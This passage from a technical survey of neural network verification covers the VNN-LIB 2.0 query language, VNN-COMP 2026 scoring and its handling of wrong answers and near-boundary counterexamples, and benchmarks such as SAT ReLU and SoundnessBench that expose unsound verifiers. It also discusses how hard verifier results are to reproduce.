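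Keeping the deployed file intact is a considerable advantage of this approach. But it works only if the compiler can invert the user's transformation, and ordinary algebra inverts it only over the reals. In binary32, a₀ + a₁ may round, so different pairs can produce the same inputs. Daggitt and colleagues say that their method is sound for any number format, assuming the algebraic solver it relies on is sound for that format.

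### Declarations in version 2.0

Daggitt (2025) announced a formal grammar, a formal semantics and ready-made parsers in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. The earlier *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard* (2025) had proposed generating a parser directly from the grammar so that teams would no longer need to write their own. According to Daggitt, the new parsers are 2 to 1000 times faster than those in some existing solvers.

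Apart from an opening line with the version number, the small network's query now looks like this:

```
(declare-network small
  (declare-input  X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0,0] 0.0) (<= X[0,0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,1] 0.0) (<= X[0,1] 1.0)))
(assert (< Y[0,0] 0.0))
```

The declaration gives each tensor a name, an element type and a shape. A type checker can then reject an index outside the shape, or a comparison between a float32 value and an int32 value. It would not catch the missing `or` in the cruise-control query, because two contradictory assertions are still well formed. Users also still have to negate the property themselves.

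The query contains no file name or ONNX tensor names. The user pairs the name `small` with an ONNX file when starting the solver, and the solver matches inputs and outputs by order. The same query therefore still applies if a new export renames the tensors or replaces a Gemm with a MatMul and an Add. Roy and colleagues designed it this way so that benchmarks would remain usable when export tools change. The user must still rerun the verifier on the new file, because the earlier verdict applies only to the original.

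Some exports, however, need a new query, such as one that changes the input's shape from [1,2] to [2]. Swapping two inputs of the same type and shape is worse, because the query still runs but constrains the wrong inputs. A VNN-LIB 2.0 query can also refer to a hidden layer's output by the layer's name in the ONNX file, so renaming the layer breaks the query.

A query may declare several networks. To check that the small network's output never falls when its first input rises, one can declare it twice:

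```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  U float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output V float32 [1,1]))
(assert (<= X[0,0] U[0,0]))
(assert (== X[0,1] U[0,1]))
(assert (> Y[0,0] V[0,0]))
```

The input limits are left out. `equal-to` means that both declarations refer to the same model file, so the solver can reuse bounds from one copy for the other without any merging. For the small network, the verdict is `sat`.

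When the second input is 2⁻²⁵, raising the first from 0.5 to 1 lowers the binary32 output from 0.25 + 2⁻²⁵ to 0.25. Rounding causes this drop, since in real arithmetic, raising the first input never lowers the output.

The query can use `isomorphic-to` for two networks with the same graph but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Roy and colleagues also suggest it for comparing a network with its quantised version. It probably wouldn't fit the quantised file shown earlier, because the extra rounding nodes change the graph. Two ordinary declarations would work there, but the outputs would still need the same element type because the language doesn't convert between types.

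### Network theories

An SMT-LIB file contains the whole problem, whereas the meaning of a VNN-LIB query depends on a separate ONNX file. ONNX has no formal semantics, and its operators change between opsets. Roy and colleagues therefore define the language in terms of a network theory, a set of definitions that someone must supply for each ONNX version. Among other things, a network theory specifies

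- which numbers each element type contains,
- which function each model computes,
- how addition, multiplication and comparison work, and
- when two models count as isomorphic.

These definitions give the query an exact meaning. The query is satisfiable if some input tensors make every assertion true when the theory's function computes the outputs. A new opset requires a new theory, but the query language can stay the same.

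Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a language in which a computer checks definitions and proofs. Agda checks that the syntax, typing rules and semantics fit together. This is useful because small slips are easy to make on paper. For example, the paper's printed typing rule for `isomorphic-to` has `equal-to` in its conclusion. Others could use the Agda version to prove that a compiler or solver handles queries correctly. The Agda version does not show that the C++ parser follows the standard, and because it takes the network theory as given, it does not establish what any ONNX operator computes.

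### Adoption in 2026

VNN-COMP adopted version 2.0 within months. All 24 benchmarks in the 2026 regular track came with queries in both versions, and four of the six in the extended track came only in version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues report that tools handled most of the 2.0 queries and fell back to version 1.0 for constructs they did not support. PyRAT added support for multiple inputs and networks, while SobolBox, a tool that searches for counterexamples, still accepted only version 1.0. The organisers want to move entirely to version 2.0 next year.

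These figures show wide support for the new syntax but are weaker evidence of support for the new features, because a benchmark that also has a 1.0 version doesn't need those features. The four benchmarks that exist only in version 2.0 contain 200 of the competition's 3,618 instances and include one on monotonicity and one on isomorphic networks.

The altered networks are also still in use. Version 2.0 allows arithmetic on inputs and outputs together, so LinearizeNN no longer needs the skip connection to express its condition, but the 2026 benchmark still uses it. Version 2.0 would not be enough for ml4acopf, because it supports multiplying two variables but not sine or cosine.

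### Real and float32 queries

Most solvers treat the network as a function over the real numbers, so strictly they cannot answer a float32 query. Roy and colleagues did not want to exclude them. They added a special type, `real`, which a query must use for all its tensors or none:

```
(declare-network small
  (declare-input  X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))
```

A user who writes `real` lets the solver ignore rounding in the network and accepts that the result may not hold for the program that runs. In the monotonicity query above, replacing float32 with `real` changes the correct verdict from sat to unsat, even though the ONNX file stays the same.

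The two types roughly correspond to practical and theoretical soundness. A `float32` query applies binary32 arithmetic to any sums in the assertions as well as to the network. A `real` query accepts a model of any element type, as long as the shapes match. If a new export converts the network from binary32 to binary16, a `float32` query will fail the type check, but a `real` query will still run.

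Making this choice explicit improves on version 1.0, but the standard cannot enforce it. A solver that receives a float32 query can still calculate over the reals and return unsat. The type specifies what the solver's developers have to prove, but a user who wants that guarantee must still check whether the solver's method provides it.

A float32 query may be ambiguous even if the solver is correct. For the earlier version of the small network with an extra neuron, the query for y ≥ 0 is sat or unsat depending on the order of addition. A network theory would have to define an order, and the ONNX specification gives no basis for choosing one. The safety-related profile may eventually define a subset of the operators precisely enough.

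A deeper problem is that a network theory assigns one function to each model, and therefore one output to each input, but some deployed programs can return different outputs for the same input, as the GPU measurements showed. To cover such a program, a user would need a separate theory for every order of operations it might use, or an extension of the standard that allows a set of outputs for each input.

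## How verifiers are benchmarked and wrong answers found

A verifier can return a wrong verdict even when the query is well written, and when it wrongly claims to have proved a property, it gives no input that would reveal the error. Most of the public evidence about wrong verdicts comes from VNN-COMP, whose organisers run many verifiers on the same problems and compare the answers.

### Rules and scoring

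Eleven teams entered 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026. The competition had 3,618 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Related instances form a benchmark, and the entrants vote on which benchmarks to use. The regular track had 3,373 instances from the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the entrants voted for. The extended track had six other benchmarks.

A correct sat or unsat answer earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150. A timeout, a crash or an "unknown" scores zero. The tool with the most points on a benchmark receives a score of 100, and the others receive scores proportional to their points. Tools are ranked by the sum of their benchmark scores.

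One wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones, so an extra answer raises a tool's expected points only if its chance of being marked wrong is below 1 in 16. However, a tool's score on a benchmark can't fall below zero. On safeNLP, a benchmark of small text classifiers, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones, so its total of 9,630 − 12,900 = −3,270 points counted as a score of 0. Without penalties, it would have scored 89 there and 51 on another benchmark, enough to finish third overall instead of fourth.

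### When nobody knows the true answer

For most instances, the organisers don't know the correct answer. If the tools disagree, each tool that answered sat must submit an input, and the organisers run the network on it with ONNX Runtime. If the output breaks the property, every unsat answer for that instance is wrong; otherwise, the sat answer is wrong. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) describe the same rule in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*.

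This is a sensible way to settle a disagreement, because anyone can check a counterexample quickly. But it also means that an unsat answer counts as correct unless some tool finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from 2023 in which Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a benchmark of vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches. None of the competing tools found a counterexample, and Marabou's results were discovered to be unsound only later. Brix and colleagues credit the discovery to the developers of α,β-CROWN. Marabou passes these networks to the solver Gurobi, which can report that no solution exists when one should.

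The same benchmark produced a similar result in 2026. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 instances. The next-best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123, and no tool found a counterexample. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the competition had little chance of exposing false ones because the benchmark's makers had removed the instances for which a strong attack found an adversarial example. They warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. In their CIFAR-100 benchmark, they deliberately kept some instances with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the total, so that false proofs could be detected.

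Four benchmarks in the regular track, with 484 instances in total, had no accepted counterexamples. A program that answered unsat to every query without opening the network would have scored 100 on each of these benchmarks. It would have scored about 73 on LinearizeNN, where only one of the 60 instances has a known counterexample, and almost nothing elsewhere. Its total of about 475 would have beaten SobolBox, a real entrant that scored 450.8.

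SobolBox samples inputs and searches around the most extreme outputs. If the range of outputs it has found contains no violation, it answers unsat without proving it. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers still counted 204 of them as correct in the regular track, because no other tool refuted them.

### Counterexamples close to the boundary

Checking a counterexample is harder when the output lies very close to the limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another because of rounding. The organisers had not noticed this in earlier years. They scored the 2025 competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that fell short of violating the property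 by up to 10⁻⁶. The table gives the number of errors in the regular track.

| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 495 |

A tolerance of one part in a million produced eight times as many errors as the exact rule. All 433 additional errors were unsat answers that had counted as correct under the exact rule. No tool's count of accepted sat answers changed. The official ranking used the exact rule, and the tolerance would have swapped fifth and sixth place.

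Either rule can give the wrong verdict on a proof. Suppose a network's largest possible output is 0.49995 and a violation needs an output of at least 0.5. The property is true, so a verifier is right to report it as proved. But with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, any output of 0.4999 or more counts as a violation. If another tool submits the input that gives 0.49995, the verifier loses 150 points despite its correct proof.

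The exact rule can instead let a false proof stand, because a counterexample it rejects for missing by a rounding error may lie right next to a real one. It is unclear how many of the 433 answers were really wrong. SobolBox gave 382 of them, and many of those were probably wrong, since its unsat answers aren't proofs. PyRAT's two are more likely to be true proofs, because it ran on a machine without a GPU, where it can round its bounds outwards.

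Ladner and colleagues describe a compromise for 2026. The organisers run each submitted input on a CPU with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime (1.26.0) and ignore any output the verifier reports. They then classify the counterexample as follows.

| Input constraints | Output computed by ONNX Runtime | Points for sat | Effect on unsat answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met exactly | Breaks the property | 10 | Each loses 150 |
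| Met exactly | Within 10⁻⁴ of breaking it | 10 | None |
| Met exactly | Further away | −150 | None |
| Not met | Any | −150 | None |

In the example, the tool that submits the input with output 0.49995 earns 10 points, and so does the tool that proved the property. Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn points. A tool is no longer penalized for a true proof because of a near miss, but a near miss also cannot refute a false proof.

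Attacks often push an input to the edge of the allowed region, where rounding can put it outside. For instance, the binary32 number nearest to 0.7 is slightly below 0.7, so it breaks a lower bound of 0.7. A tool that submits this number can lose 150 points even if the network violates the property at exactly 0.7. Developers can avoid this by rounding inputs towards the inside of the region.

Ladner and colleagues concede that the new rule doesn't fully solve the problem. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so a counterexample extremely close to the limit may be classified differently depending on the details of the computation. Specifying the software makes the judgement repeatable within the competition, but no such rule can define validity independently of an implementation. Even within the competition, counterexamples from two tools may run on different processors, because the organisers run each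 one on the type of machine that the tool's developers chose.

The rule could also penalise a theoretically sound verifier. The earlier network with an extra neuron satisfies y ≥ 0 over the reals, but the organisers would accept the origin as a counterexample if ONNX Runtime added that neuron's constants from left to right. For such a network, they would in effect be testing practical soundness in one environment, although most entrants claim only theoretical soundness.

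### The errors of 2026

Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in 2026, all in the regular track. Ladner and colleagues count refuted proofs together with rejected or missing counterexamples, although these are very different faults. Readers can separate some of the errors using the results for each benchmark, because a tool can lose points for a false proof only where another tool has an accepted counterexample.

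| Tool | Errors | Benchmarks | Likely kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17, mainly safeNLP (661) | Rejected counterexamples |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) | Unclear |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), three others (4) | Unclear |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU | False proofs |
| ACT | 10 | Dist Shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) | At least two rejected counterexamples |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN | False proofs |
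| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU | Unclear |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench | Rejected counterexample |

Agate accounts for 84% of the errors. Its developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples before output. The results fit this explanation, since the organisers accepted 254 of Agate's unsat answers but none of its counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's only error was on an instance for which the organisers list no result. No verifier had an accepted counterexample for that instance, so the penalty can't have been for an unsat answer refuted by a counterexample.

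Counting also shows that at most one of ACT's three errors on ACAS Xu can be a false proof, because ACT correctly answered 46 of the 47 instances with accepted counterexamples. Its results on Dist Shift, which tests image classifiers on distorted digits, look more worrying. ACT answered all 72 instances and correctly reported the 64 without a counterexample as proved, but it got seven of the other eight wrong. The published tables don't show whether those seven answers were false proofs. If they were, they would be a good reason to doubt ACT's 200 proofs for the vision transformers.

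The 140 errors that NeuralSAT and nnenum made on safeNLP are the hardest to interpret. The new input rule may have caused many of them, since NeuralSAT had only five errors in the whole regular track of 2025 and both competition reports list the same version of its code. But the code may still have changed, because the reports sometimes repeat a tool's entry from the year before. Checking the published result files to see whether each wrong answer was sat or unsat could resolve the question.

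PyRAT, NNV, Bright, n2v and Vibecheck had no errors. Vibecheck came second overall, and its developers say they created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. Almost 1,200 instances in the regular track had an accepted counterexample, and Vibecheck did not report a false proof for any of them. This is good evidence against a gross fault in its proofs, but weaker evidence that its 1,947 unsat answers are all correct, since nobody has checked those proofs independently.

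### SAT ReLU

A benchmark with known answers can test a verifier without relying on other tools. SAT ReLU, proposed by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, turns random logic formulas into neural networks. Each formula is made of clauses, such as "a or not b", and is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for its variables makes every clause true. The benchmark has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, with 2 to 100 variables each.

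The network takes a number between 0 and 1 for each variable and returns two outputs. When every input is exactly 0 or 1, the first output, y₁, reaches 1 only if those values make the formula true. The second, y₂, is positive if any input is strictly between 0 and 1. A counterexample is an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, so one exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Such a network can have one neuron per clause and two per variable. For the clause "a or b", the neuron ReLU(1 − a − b) returns 0 if either variable is 1, and 1 if both are 0. A negated variable enters as 1 − a. Subtracting the outputs of all the clause neurons from 1 gives y₁. Summing a − ReLU(2a − 1) over all variables gives y₂. Each term in this sum is 0 when its variable is 0 or 1, and positive in between.

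No assignment of true and false to a and b satisfies all four of the clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b", so the correct verdict is unsat. But at a = b = 0.5, every clause neuron returns 0 and y₁ = 1. Only y₂, which is also 1 there, rules this input out. A verifier that considers the outputs separately can't prove the property, because y₁ can reach 1 and y₂ can reach 0, but never on the same input.

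This construction makes mistakes at the boundary easy to trigger because the largest value of y₁ is exactly 1 for every satisfiable formula, including this one. A verifier that treats an upper limit of exactly 1 as excluding y₁ ≥ 1, or whose rounding pushes the computed limit just below 1, can return unsat whether or not the formula is satisfiable. Unsat is the correct answer for half of the benchmark.

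SuperSimple's results fit this pattern. It is a deliberately minimal verifier that tries an attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting cases. It found 34 counterexamples and had 31 unsat answers accepted. All 14 of its errors were on satisfiable formulas. If the boundary explanation is correct, its 31 accepted answers don't have valid proofs either.

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 instances correctly. PyRAT answered 89 and made no errors, and CORA had 99 correct answers and one wrong. A perfect result here does not rule out faulty proofs, since α,β-CROWN gave false ones on this benchmark when Tsao and Talbot switched off the quick searches for counterexamples.

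The organisers don't yet use the known answers for scoring, though they say they will explore doing so. This made no difference for SAT ReLU in 2026, because the tools found counterexamples for all 50 satisfiable formulas. ReluSplitter's pairs of equivalent networks allow a similar check even when the answer is unknown.

### Hidden counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to test verifiers on properties known to be false. For each property, they planted a counterexample that attacks are unlikely to find, so that a verifier would have to attempt a proof.

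They started from random points with random labels. For half of the points, they chose another point within the allowed distance and gave it the wrong label. They then trained a network to mislabel these chosen points but resist attacks everywhere else. The two aims conflict, and ordinary training against attacks produced no hidden counterexamples in their tests. Training worked much better when they limited how strongly the network preferred the wrong label, because a strong preference makes the point easier for attacks to find. They also had to keep training on attacks from many earlier rounds, since learning to resist a new attack often undid the network's resistance to old ones.

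Finally, they attacked the finished networks with far more effort than a verifier normally uses, and discarded every planted counterexample that the attacks found. This left 206 of the 260 counterexamples, spread over 25 of the 26 networks. In the two networks they examined closely, the distance from a planted counterexample to a correctly labelled input averaged 0.00026 and 0.00073. These distances are small enough for attacks to miss the counterexamples, but thousands of times larger than the gaps between binary32 numbers of that size, so rounding in the network can't explain why a verifier misses them.

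Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers and found false proofs from three:

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh, vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 0 | |

The figures for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are from runs that split cases by neuron. When the runs split the input region instead, α,β-CROWN produced seven false proofs and NeuralSAT produced four.

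α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both used a library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds, and the library assumed that a pooling window always moves by exactly its own width. When it moved by a different amount, the library computed wrong bounds without any warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Anyone who had used NeuralSAT as a second opinion on α,β-CROWN would have seen two verifiers agree on a false result, so agreement between tools is worth much less when they share code. The cause of Marabou's false proofs remains unknown, although its developers suspect the way it interacts with Gurobi's quadratic solver.

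A clean result on this benchmark can mean little, because a tool that always runs out of time would pass. PyRAT gave no false proofs for the networks with average pooling, but it also proved none of the ordinary properties for those networks.

The benchmark also misses large faults. Zhou and colleagues deliberately damaged α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and ran them on four of the convolutional networks. In one experiment, the verifiers randomly discarded some of the subproblems created by splitting, and produced no false proof until they discarded 38% to 45% of them. A plausible reason is that each split creates two subproblems, so a verifier that discards fewer than half may still accumulate more than it can settle and run out of time before it can report a proof. In another experiment, the first false proof appeared only when the verifiers made their bounds 26% to 50% too narrow. Such a test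 would not reveal rounding errors of one part in ten million.

VNN-COMP 2026 used a newer set of 60 instances, proposed by α,β-CROWN's developers and inspired by the original benchmark. The table omits tools that solved none of these instances.

| Tool | Accepted proofs | Accepted counterexamples | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
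| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

By then, the best tools could find most of these counterexamples. α,β-CROWN may have led partly because its developers proposed the benchmark, but Vibecheck, from an outside team, also found most of them, with 39. This is progress for search methods, but it makes the benchmark a weaker test of proofs. Zhou and colleagues had recommended retraining the networks whenever stronger attacks appear.

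All eight of NeuralSAT's errors were on instances with an accepted counterexample. They may be false proofs, which the benchmark was designed to expose, or counterexamples that the organisers rejected.

The choice of networks also limits the 2026 version, which uses only fully connected layers, convolutions, ReLUs and operations that rearrange data. In the original tests, every false proof involved average pooling, tanh or a vision transformer, so the 2026 version would have missed all the bugs that the original found.

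### Comparing bounds with sampled runs

All these tests judge a verifier by its final verdict, but faulty reasoning can lead to a correct verdict. The small network from the first section shows how. Its second neuron computes z₂ = x₁ − x₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1. Suppose a programmer forgets that a negative weight swaps the limits. The verifier computes a lower limit of 0 − 0 = 0 and an upper limit of 1 − 1 = 0, and concludes that z₂ is always 0. With the same mistake in the last layer, it obtains

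y ≥ 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25

and returns unsat for the property y ≥ 0. The verdict is correct, and the bound even happens to be the true minimum. No counterexample exists, so the competition would award 10 points, and the bug would remain in the code until it produced a false proof for some other network.

Liu and Sui (2026), in *Detecting Unsoundness in Neural Network Verifiers via Concrete-Abstract Consistency*, look for unsoundness inside the verifier's calculation by running the network on sampled inputs and comparing the results with the bounds the verifier computed. Sound bounds must contain every value that can occur, so a single value outside them reveals a fault. In the example, the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives z₂ = 1, which lies outside the computed range from 0 to 0. Almost any random input would expose the same bug.

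A developer can run such a check on any network, including one whose properties are all true, without a second verifier or a known answer. If the comparison covers each layer, it also shows where the bounds first go wrong. Once a false proof has turned up, the developer can also use DelBugV, a tool that Zhou and colleagues describe as shrinking the network that triggers the bug until only the responsible part is left.

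Sampling still can't prove that a bound is sound. If a neuron's true range is −1 to 1 and the verifier computes −0.9999 to 1, random inputs will rarely produce a value in the missing part. The sampled run rounds too, so a value 10⁻⁷ outside its bound might come from the verifier's arithmetic or from the network's. The developer therefore has to choose a tolerance, as VNN-COMP's organisers did for counterexamples. The check also covers only the bounds. According to Ladner and colleagues, ACT includes this check, yet at least two of ACT's penalties in 2026 were for rejected counterexamples, which a comparison of bounds would not catch. In the long term, VNN-COMP's organisers want to require a proof with every unsat answer, which would let them check the verifier's reasoning instead of waiting for a counterexample.

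## Repeating a verification result

Until verifiers supply proofs that others can check, anyone who doubts an unsat verdict has to try to obtain it again. They can run the same tool on the same files, run a different tool on those files, or export the network again and verify the new file.

Rerunning a verifier, using a second verifier and exporting the program again test different things, as the earlier tracing example shows. The exported file kept only the branch that returns x, so a verifier proved a property that the program violates. Rerunning that verifier or using a second one on the same file gives unsat again, because the proof is correct for that file. If the developer exports the program again with x = −1 as the example input, the new file keeps only the other branch and the verdict becomes sat.

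A rerun tests whether the record of the first run is complete and whether the tool behaves consistently. It rarely exposes a bug, because the same bug usually produces the same wrong answer. Running a second tool tests the verdict, unless both tools share the faulty code, as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did for average pooling. Verifying a new export tests whether the verdict depends on how the network was converted.

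### Lost verdicts and contradictory ones

As when comparing two versions of a network, a second run that returns unknown instead of unsat has only failed to prove the property. If it returns sat instead, that points to an error or to a difference in the files or the arithmetic. The quickest way to start looking for the cause is to run the reported counterexample on both files.

An unknown verdict gives no evidence that a property holds. *Cubing for Tuning* (2025) describes 235 queries, each checking whether a pattern of active neurons guarantees a particular class. Earlier work had found that the patterns correlated with the classes. Using a better search, the paper was the first to show that almost none of the patterns guarantee their class.

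In the 2025 competition, two tools contradicted each other on a CIFAR-100 benchmark with 200 instances. Kaulen and colleagues credited NNV with 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN with 29 counterexamples, a total of 219, so the tools must have disagreed on at least 19 instances. Under the scoring with a small tolerance, NNV lost exactly 19 of its proofs. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees. Its use here would explain the conflict, but the published tables don't show which method produced each answer.

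### What can change a rerun

Time limits are the most common cause of a lost verdict. In 2026, each ACAS Xu instance had a limit of 116 seconds. On instance 53, α,β-CROWN took 2.18 seconds and Bright took 98.5. On a machine 20% slower, α,β-CROWN would still finish well within the limit, but Bright would need 118 seconds and time out.

The organisers also extend each tool's time limit to compensate for its start-up time, which they measure on tiny networks. ACT's start-up time was 10.9 seconds, and safeNLP instances have a limit of 20 seconds, so rerunning ACT without the extension would leave it only about 9 seconds to verify each instance.

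GPU memory can matter more than speed. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that standard implementations of bound propagation must fit all their weights and coefficients on one GPU. To bound a layer of 65,536 neurons in terms of an earlier layer of the same size, a verifier may need a coefficient for every pair, or 2³² coefficients. These take up about 17 GB in binary32, which would fit on the competition's 24 GB A10G but leave no room for anything else on its 16 GB V100. They would fit on neither GPU in binary64. A verifier can compute them in smaller batches, but this takes longer and may cause a timeout. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapt α,β-CROWN to spread the matrices over several GPUs.

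Some tools also depend on commercial software. α,β-CROWN needs a Gurobi licence for certain benchmarks, and CORA and NNV need MATLAB. nnenum can use either Gurobi or the free solver GLPK, so two people with the same copy may be running different solvers. Ladner and colleagues' summary table shows no licence for Bright or Vibecheck, but both tools' own entries name Gurobi. A new solver version may search in a different order, which can change the running time, and it may fix or introduce bugs.

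Most verifiers first search for a counterexample from random starting points. If each start has a 2% chance of finding one, a hundred starts will all miss with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. A sound verifier that misses the counterexample will normally return unknown. An unsound one may report a false proof, as α,β-CROWN did on SAT ReLU when Tsao and Talbot switched the search off. A different random seed could therefore change an unsound verifier's result from sat to unsat. Fixing the seed repeats the starting points, but a slower machine may try fewer of them, and different rounding can change the path of the search.

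### Settings tuned to the benchmark

*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) explains that many of the most successful tools combine several strategies, each with its own parameters, and that performance can vary greatly depending on which strategies and parameters are chosen. The rules allowed teams to tune their tools for each benchmark, and in effect for each network. In 2024 and 2025, teams had to choose their settings before they saw the final instances, which limits overfitting but doesn't help a user with a new network.

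A solver's settings can greatly affect how many queries it solves and how quickly. *Cubing for Tuning* describes a method for tuning these settings on pieces of the problem to be solved. One configuration it found for Marabou solved roughly twice as many of 235 queries as Marabou's default single-threaded mode, and was more than twice as fast on a second set. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kaulen and Hoos on automatically configuring α,β-CROWN as a sign of how complex it has become to set up such tools.

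SuperSimple, the deliberately minimal verifier, roughly indicates what someone can achieve without this expertise. It uses the same bound library as α,β-CROWN but ran on a machine without a GPU. It settled 1,551 of the 3,373 instances (46%) in the 2026 regular track, while α,β-CROWN settled 94%. A user who knows only that "linear bound propagation" proved a property may therefore fail to repeat the proof.

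Independent comparisons avoid some of this tuning. Manino and colleagues tested general software verifiers on neural network code as an expert user would, with few or no changes to the tools' configuration. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, found that no single algorithm was best on every kind of problem and that the algorithms had highly complementary strengths. A good second tool will therefore often return "unknown" on a property that the first one proved, and this shouldn't count against the proof.

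### Two years of results

ACAS Xu is the best benchmark for comparing results across years, because its ten properties and 45 networks are fixed. Seven tools entered in both 2025 and 2026. The table shows how many of the 186 instances each tool proved, refuted and answered wrongly.

| Tool | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 / 47 / 0 | 139 / 47 / 0 |
| PyRAT | 139 / 46 / 0 | 139 / 47 / 0 |
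| NeuralSAT | 139 / 47 / 0 | 139 / 44 / 0 |
| nnenum | 139 / 47 / 0 | 139 / 44 / 1 |
| CORA | 137 / 46 / 0 | 137 / 47 / 0 |
| NNV | 71 / 39 / 0 | 130 / 47 / 0 |
| SobolBox | 118 / 43 / 1 | 115 / 42 / 0 |

These results are reassuring. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 instances with no errors under either scoring rule, so they must have agreed on every one. One of them, nnenum, ran on a CPU and works with a different kind of set from α,β-CROWN's linear bounds, so its agreement with α,β-CROWN is more convincing than agreement between two similar tools. PyRAT proved 139 properties in both years, despite moving from a CPU machine to a GPU machine. Almost all the changes between the two years are in coverage, and the largest is an improvement in NNV.

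nnenum's error is the exception. It occurred on instance 49, which nnenum must have refuted correctly in 2025, when it solved the whole benchmark. If the 2026 error was a false proof and not a rejected counterexample, two versions of one tool really contradicted each other.

NeuralSAT appears to come closest to a published rerun, because both reports list the same commit (the identifier of an exact version of the code) and the same type of machine. But in the later report it failed to settle three instances that it had refuted the year before, and it proved six instances instead of four on a benchmark called cersyve. Its start-up time also fell from 5.9 to 3.2 seconds, which suggests that the code or its libraries had changed after all.

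Other benchmarks keep their names but not necessarily their files. α,β-CROWN settled every instance of 14 identically named benchmarks in both years. For eight of them, the totals stayed the same. For the other six, the number of instances stayed the same but the verdicts shifted:

| Benchmark | Proved / refuted, 2025 | Proved / refuted, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Collins RUL | 39 / 23 | 45 / 17 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 15 / 17 | 20 / 12 |
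| safeNLP | 433 / 647 | 418 / 662 |
| MalBeWare | 131 / 19 | 121 / 29 |
| Dist Shift | 65 / 7 | 64 / 8 |
| VGGNet16 | 17 / 1 | 18 / 0 |

New instances are the most likely explanation for the changed results. If the Collins RUL files had stayed the same, at least six of the 2026 proofs would contradict counterexamples accepted in 2025, and eight tools would have made the same mistakes. The benchmark's makers also supply a script that picks new input points from a random seed, and safeNLP's makers select its instances at random. The change in Dist Shift is harder to judge. It could come from a new instance, or three tools could have wrongly proved one property in 2025 and someone found the counterexample in 2026. Only comparing the files can rule out such an error.

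Neither competition report compares verdicts instance by instance with the previous year's, and the organisers still list benchmarks for tracking progress between years as a future idea. No outside team appears to have published a full rerun of a competition, and no one seems to have re-exported a benchmark's networks with a different tool and compared the verdicts. CAISAR's rewritten ACAS Xu files come closest, and the false counterexamples they produced suggest that such a study would be worthwhile.

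### The competition's remedies

VNN-COMP does more for repeatability than most research papers. The organisers publish the benchmarks, result files and scoring scripts. Each team supplies scripts that install its tool and any licences without manual steps, and that run the tool on a given network and property with a given time limit.

People can use public results to correct a ranking without rerunning anything. In 2024 the organisers penalised NeuralSAT and CORA for correct answers in an unexpected output format, and NeuralSAT received an overall score of 0. Brix and colleagues added updated results to their report.

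The reports also list a commit for most tools, but these are not always reliable. CORA's entries for 2024 and 2025 give the same commit, although the later entry describes a new method for narrowing down the unsafe inputs. α,β-CROWN's entries link to a repository for each year's competition but don't name a commit. Even a correct commit doesn't determine the versions of libraries such as PyTorch unless the installation script specifies them.

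In 2026 the organisers also released their evaluation platform. Anyone can install it on their own server, where it runs the benchmarks in a Docker container, which packages a program with its libraries. The container imitates a run on the competition's rented Amazon machines. The platform is mainly meant to let teams test their tools without spending the organisers' budget, but it also makes independent reruns much easier. The server's processor, GPU and graphics driver may still differ from those of the original machine, so time limits, memory and rounding can change the outcome.

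### A record of one run

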